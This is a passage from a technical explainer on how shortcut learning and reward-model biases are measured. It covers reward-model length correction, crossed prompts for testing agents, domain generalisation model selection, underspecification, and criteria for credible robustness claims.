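where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how far training may move it. Suppose one kind of overconfident answer makes up 0.1% of the original model's output and its reward is 3 higher than that of the rest. With $\beta=0.5$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^6\approx403$, and it makes up 29% of the output after training. A few hundred stored answers might not include a single example.

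Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the score uses the true reward. Their proof keeps the answers and the corrected reward the same but varies the starting model, and the outcome ranges from success to harm.

They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the corrected versions of the four newer models penalised length on one benchmark and rewarded it on another. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

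### Crossed evaluation prompts

A developer can expose these shortcuts by testing the agent on each kind of task with each value of the suspected cue. For a search tool, this gives four combinations. The invented figures below are the share of prompts in each combination on which the agent correctly decided whether to search.

| Task and cue | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question, cue | 98% | 93% |
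| Factual question, no cue | 72% | 90% |
| Mathematics, no cue | 99% | 97% |
| Mathematics, cue | 60% | 95% |

If the cue normally accompanies factual questions, an ordinary validation set contains only the first and third cells. On that set, checkpoint A scores 98.5% and B scores 95%, but B scores 90% in its worst cell, against 60% for A. Choosing by worst-cell score also avoids having to calculate the share of crossed prompts at which the two checkpoints' averages would be equal. The factual cells rule out an agent that never searches, which the mathematics cells alone would not.

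Each question should appear both with and without the cue, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The developer should report tool calls and final accuracy separately, and include a model trained without the cue as a baseline. For a game agent, the developer should count how often it gets the goal, how often it reaches the goal's old location without getting the goal, and how often it gets stuck or dies. Getting stuck or dying shows a lack of skill rather than a shortcut.

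Testing a reward model for length bias requires pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer. Pairs with a shorter right answer reveal a preference for length, while those with a longer right answer reveal a penalty on it. The two kinds need separate scores because a model that always picks the longer answer gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and the 50% average hides its preference.

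After correcting a reward model, the developer also has to check how it changes a language model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either training a model briefly on the corrected reward or sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. They advise using at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A developer choosing checkpoints this way would generate new answers from each one and reserve some crossed prompts, preferably with differently worded cues, for the final test.

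These experiments compare training data and rewards, not rules for choosing a checkpoint, so the evidence for selecting by the worst cell still comes from image and text classifiers. Worst-class accuracy, the best substitute for group labels in many of those studies, has no obvious equivalent for open-ended answers. The closest thing to last-layer retraining is a correction by Fein and colleagues, which removes one direction from the final hidden values of a reward model, a model that scores text. It reduced the biases about length, expressed doubt and answer position, but flattery and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to reduce. None of these experiments tests whether refitting the last layer would remove a shortcut from a model that writes text or chooses tools. They also don't show how the crossed scores of a language-model agent change over a long run, since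 the tool-use study stopped after 30 updates.

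## Judging a reported gain in robustness

A new method can look more robust than standard training because it depends less on shortcuts, or because its developers searched more settings, had better validation data or got a lucky random seed. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) checked how much of the progress in domain generalisation remained when they tuned every method in the same way. Researchers in this field train a model on data from several sources, called domains (such as photographs, cartoons and sketches), and test it on a domain that was absent from training.

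"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine methods, including standard training, on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn for testing. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Repeating only the final training run would not have shown whether a method came out ahead just because one of its 20 combinations happened to be good.

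### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used three rules to choose among the 20 candidates:

- **Training-domain validation** pools held-out examples from all the training domains and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** tests each combination of settings on domains it hasn't seen. The developer trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and measures accuracy on it. The settings with the best average are then used to train a model on all the training domains.
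- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. Each method got only 20 looks at these data, one per combination and always at the final checkpoint, so early stopping was impossible.

The table gives accuracy on held-out domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every training domain. Group DRO here treats each domain as a group, and the MMD method makes the distribution of features similar across domains.

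| | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, standard training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Colored MNIST, group DRO | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| Colored MNIST, MMD | 51.8% | 42.6% | 63.4% |
| All seven datasets, standard training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| All seven datasets, best other method | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

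"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that no method beat standard training by more than one point, averaged over seven datasets, under any rule for selecting the model. Its standard training also beat the best published result on all four datasets where it makes that comparison. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the scores were 85.7% and 84.5%. The paper attributes this to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning, and accepts that some older methods might improve just as much with the same changes.

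Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets with a deliberate shortcut. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in its three domains, and shape matches it in 75%. When the 10% domain is held out, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled validation images. A model that follows colour therefore beats one that follows shape by ten points in validation, but scores about 10% in the test. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, ran 12 methods in this setting with training-domain validation, and all scored between 9.7% and 10.5%. The 52.0% in the table doesn't show this failure because it averages the three held-out domains. If accuracy on the hardest domain is 10%, the other two must average about 73%.

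Leaving one domain out did even worse, though it seems the more careful rule, probably because Colored MNIST has too few domains. Holding out the 90% domain leaves only the 80% and 10% domains, so each trial model trains on one and is scored on the other. In each training domain, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does, but its meaning is reversed in the scoring domain. A model that follows colour therefore gets 10% in one trial and 20% in the other. A network that learns nothing gets 50%, so the rule selects settings too poor for the network to learn.

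With test-domain validation, IRM is 11.7 points better than standard training on Colored MNIST but 1.8 points worse on average on the other six datasets. Comparing IRM's 70.2% on Colored MNIST with the 52.0% that standard training gets with training-domain validation would inflate the gain to 18.2 points. More than a third of that gain would come from giving only IRM access to the test domain.

### The debate over test-domain selection

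Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject test-domain selection as a valid way to benchmark, because a method meant for unseen conditions shouldn't use labels from those conditions. With unlimited access to those labels, a developer could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models, and that researchers should clearly label any results that relied on test-domain selection.

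Training-domain data may not provide any way to rank the models. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes three artificial tasks with signals and video, in which the core feature and the shortcut match the label as often as shape and colour, respectively, do in Colored MNIST. All nine methods averaged about 10% accuracy with training-domain validation. When test-domain validation was used instead, standard training averaged 23.7%, IRM 54.1% and a related method called VREx 54.7%.

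Only the signal task, where IRM and VREx scored 58.8% and 63.7%, gives any sign that the two methods had learned the core feature and that the usual selection rule was hiding their success. The tasks have two labels, so guessing gives 50%. On the two video tasks, both methods scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, which a network that had learned nothing would also get. On five real datasets with training-domain validation, they averaged 62.6% and 59.6%, below the 66.4% of standard training.

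Lyu and colleagues tried to find a better score for choosing models using only the training domains. They prove a trade-off between low classification error and features whose distribution is similar in seen and unseen domains, so choosing the model with the lowest error may favour one that transfers badly. Their score gives 80% of the weight to the classification loss and 20% to a measure of how much the features differ between domains. On the hardest Colored MNIST domain, it chose better models for nine of the 12 methods, but the best of them reached only 15.6% accuracy, far less than a constant answer would have achieved.

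Less information about the test domain leaks into model selection when one model has to work on several test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, define leakage as the accuracy gained by selecting on test-domain data instead of training-domain data. When they chose a separate model for each test domain, the gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points on two large image datasets. When they chose one model for three test domains, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. They also point out that researchers can leak test information before the search begins, by using earlier test results to decide which settings to try.

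Pretraining can also leak information about the held-out domains. Yu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet and trained only its last layer on the training domains of Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects. It averaged 67.9% on the held-out domains, compared with 65.5% when they trained the whole network. When they started from a network pretrained without labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Much of the score on such a benchmark therefore reflects how closely the test images resemble ImageNet.

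Whether it is legitimate to select a model using test-domain data depends on the claim. A hospital that can label 200 of its own scans can use them to choose a model, as long as it keeps other scans for the final test. The claim is then that the method works given 200 labelled scans from the new hospital, and the baseline must get the same 200 scans, perhaps to refit its last layer. This kind of selection can't support a claim about hospitals from which no data have been collected.

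Recent benchmarks mostly report results for both selection rules. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares 16 methods for recognising human activities from body-worn sensors. It mainly selects models by training-domain validation, but also reports the result of the best settings on the test domain as an upper limit, which was nearly two points higher. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same under both rules. It changed more with the type of network. ERM++, a tuned variant of standard training, ranked first with a convolutional network and 14th with a transformer. These data have no planted shortcut, so the stable ranking is no evidence that the two rules would agree when a strong shortcut is present. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) holds the networks, data splits, settings and selection rule constant across nine methods that combine several kinds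 of input.

### Models with equal validation scores

Even a fair selection rule can't distinguish between two models with the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions.

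| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority examples correct | 940 of 950 | 910 of 950 |
| Minority examples correct | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Average accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy if half the examples were minority | 59.5% | 87.9% |

The network, data and loss that the developer chooses don't determine which of the two results from training, so the outcome may depend on a detail as trivial as the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues exposed such differences with stress tests, which evaluate a trained model in conditions chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy varied much more on corrupted photographs, such as pixelated ones, than on ordinary test photographs, where it hardly varied. Networks that grade eye disease from retinal photographs likewise differed on images from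 a type of camera missing from the training data.

A small spread in average accuracy is therefore no reason to trust a single run's worst-group accuracy. If two equally good methods both vary as much as standard training did on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds), chance alone produces these differences between them:

| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference |
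|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |

It takes about seven runs of each method for a five-point gain to equal two standard errors. That number is rough because it relies on an estimate from three seeds, and the true number could be much higher or lower. Reporting only the best run makes the comparison less reliable, because the best of five runs would on average be 5.5 points above the method's mean, a difference as large as many published gains.

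### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Some evidence suggests that models that do better on familiar data also do better elsewhere, which would make these concerns less important. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of test sets, one with the same distribution as the training data and one from new conditions. On many pairs, the two accuracies rose together, and when they were rescaled and plotted against each other, the models lay almost on a straight line. Exceptions included the Camelyon17 tissue samples.

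Standard models' accuracy in new conditions sometimes rises along a line with their accuracy on familiar data. Where it does, a robustness method has to score above that line, not just above the old model. In an invented example, standard models with 90% accuracy on familiar data get 70% in new conditions, and those with 94% get 76%. A new method gets 94% and 77%. In new conditions, it is seven points better than the weaker standard model, but only one point better than the standard model that matches it on familiar data. Researchers call this gain over the line effective robustness, and readers can't calculate it from a paper that reports only accuracy in new conditions.

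In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that on some datasets, including Camelyon17, the models that did best on familiar, in-distribution (ID) data did worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data from new conditions. They argue that earlier studies missed this because the models they compared were too alike, and they deliberately trained their own models to differ. Keeping only the models with the best in-distribution scores discards the ones that would reveal the inverse relation.

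Both patterns follow from the earlier example in which the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%. Compare a model that uses only the core feature with one that follows the shortcut:

| How often the shortcut is right in the new conditions | Change in familiar accuracy | Change in new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | +5 points | +2 points |
| 80% | +5 points | −10 points |
| 10% | +5 points | −80 points |

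The two accuracies rise together in the first row even though the better-scoring model relies entirely on the shortcut. They also rise together if the models differ mainly in how well they recognise the core feature, since that helps everywhere. A rising line can therefore occur with heavy shortcut use, provided that relying on the shortcut doesn't lower accuracy under the new conditions.

### Benchmarks that can't reveal a shortcut

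Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in the shortcut, which is what they are supposed to test. They base this on two findings. Standard training often has the highest accuracy on these benchmarks, and models that are more accurate in-distribution usually do better in the new conditions too. If the argument is right, a small gain over standard training on these benchmarks is weak evidence about shortcuts, and so is the finding that no method beats it.

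A benchmark can also contain a harmful shift that its average conceals. In an invented test set of 1,000 images, a developer replaces one model with another that has higher in-distribution accuracy:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 600 images where the shortcut still works | 60% | 80% |
| 400 images where it misleads | 70% | 55% |
| All 1,000 | 64% | 70% |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for images like the 400. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test set. A search for a pattern will tend to find some of it by chance, so anyone using such a subset should confirm the pattern on models not used in the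 search. The images might also just be hard. To avoid confusing difficulty with spurious correlation, the researchers separated out the most often misclassified examples, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*.

Gains in robustness are also harder to judge when a method builds on a large pretrained model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks aren't clearly separated from each other. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, already does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical images. For a method built on such a model, the benchmarks may not contain any unseen domains.

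Before trusting a gain, a reader can check whether the benchmark has a shortcut and whether that shortcut fails in the test data. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, sorts existing ones this way. Waterbirds and CelebA have an explicit shortcut but no unseen domain. WILDS and most of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used have unseen domains but no explicit shortcut. Colored MNIST has both, but classifying coloured digits has no practical use.

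The training domains also matter. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three in Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of the added images, the methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the rest. When colour was reversed in the added domain too, the gap narrowed greatly, because the training data now always included a domain that contradicted the shortcut. Results reported on "Colored MNIST" in two papers could therefore come from very different problems.

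Whether a special method can improve on standard training also depends on how strong the shortcut is. In the intensive-care data, Zhang and colleagues found that domain-generalisation methods beat standard training significantly only when the added shortcut was extreme. Even then, the methods did much worse than standard training did on data without the added shortcut.

### Benchmarks that disagree

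A method that outperforms others on one shortcut benchmark may do worse than them on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results from Yang and colleagues' large comparison. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. The correlation was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

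Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a benchmark. Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no gap to fix. Methods should differ in worst-group accuracy so that the benchmark can rank them. That ranking should also largely match the rankings from other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which problems are similar, they train one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They compare how well the two explain the labels $Y$ of the worst test group given its inputs $X$:

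$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the shortcut is a large part of what makes the task hard for this kind of network. Counting how often the shortcut and label coincide wouldn't measure this, because a network that takes only greyscale images as input can't use colour, however well colour predicts the label.

In the next table, the spread across groups is the standard deviation of group accuracies under standard training, and the spread across methods is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies. The last column measures how strongly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher values are better.

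| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

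ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks recognise objects by their backgrounds, fails all three requirements. Its groups barely differ under standard training, so a high score there can't show that a method removed a shortcut. MultiNLI fails only the requirement about agreement. That result is less certain because it comes from comparing MultiNLI with all the other benchmarks, most of which are image datasets, and Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ isn't comparable between image and text networks. Waterbirds may have scored highest partly because the comparison included Citybirds, a near-copy with city and countryside backgrounds that the researchers built as a check.

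They suggest that a team with a new dataset should calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and use the method that does best there. They tested this rule on eight datasets against two simpler ones: taking the method with the best average over all benchmarks, or over only the valid ones. The nearest-benchmark rule gave the best or joint-best result on five of the eight. Averaged over all eight, however, it beat the all-benchmark rule by only about 0.35 points and trailed the valid-benchmark rule by about 0.8. Most of that deficit comes from MetaShift, where the nearest-benchmark rule led to a method that scored 72.3% and the valid-benchmark rule to one that scored 80.0%.

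So the evidence supports discarding invalid benchmarks more strongly than relying on one similar benchmark. Four methods did well consistently: reweighting, resampling, group DRO and a form of classifier retraining. All the results used group labels to select models, and calculating $K$ also requires them, so a team without such labels can't follow this procedure. Bell and colleagues also say that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels reinforce harmful views. Following that advice would remove one of the few standard datasets with a strong shortcut that wasn't added deliberately.

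### What a credible report states

A reader can judge most claimed gains from seven pieces of information:

- **Group labels.** The report should say how many examples had them and whether the researchers used them for training, refitting, selection or only the final test. The same goes for any labelled data from the test domain.
- **Search budget.** This means the number of combinations tried for each method, the ranges of the settings and how the researchers chose those ranges. Equal numbers of trials can still be unfair to a method with many settings. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, a method called MLDG scored about 25% where standard training scored about 75%, and they suspect that their limited search missed its good settings.
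- **Selection score.** The report should name the score and the data behind it, since this choice alone shifted worst-group accuracy by more than ten points in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. The score that chose the model can't double as the result, since Delzer and Bender found that validation scores greatly overstated how well their corrected models did on test data.
- **Stopping rule.** Readers need the length of the run, how often the researchers saved a checkpoint, which score picked one, and the result at the final checkpoint.
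- **Minority counts.** These should cover the training, validation and test data separately, so that readers can work out the sampling error.
- **Seeds.** The report should give the number of runs and the result of each, or at least the mean and standard deviation, and say whether the researchers repeated the search or only the final training.
- **An equally tuned baseline.** Standard training should get the same network, pretraining, augmentation, number of trials, selection rule and labelled data as the new method. A weak baseline accounted for most of the gain first reported for spectral decoupling on CelebA.
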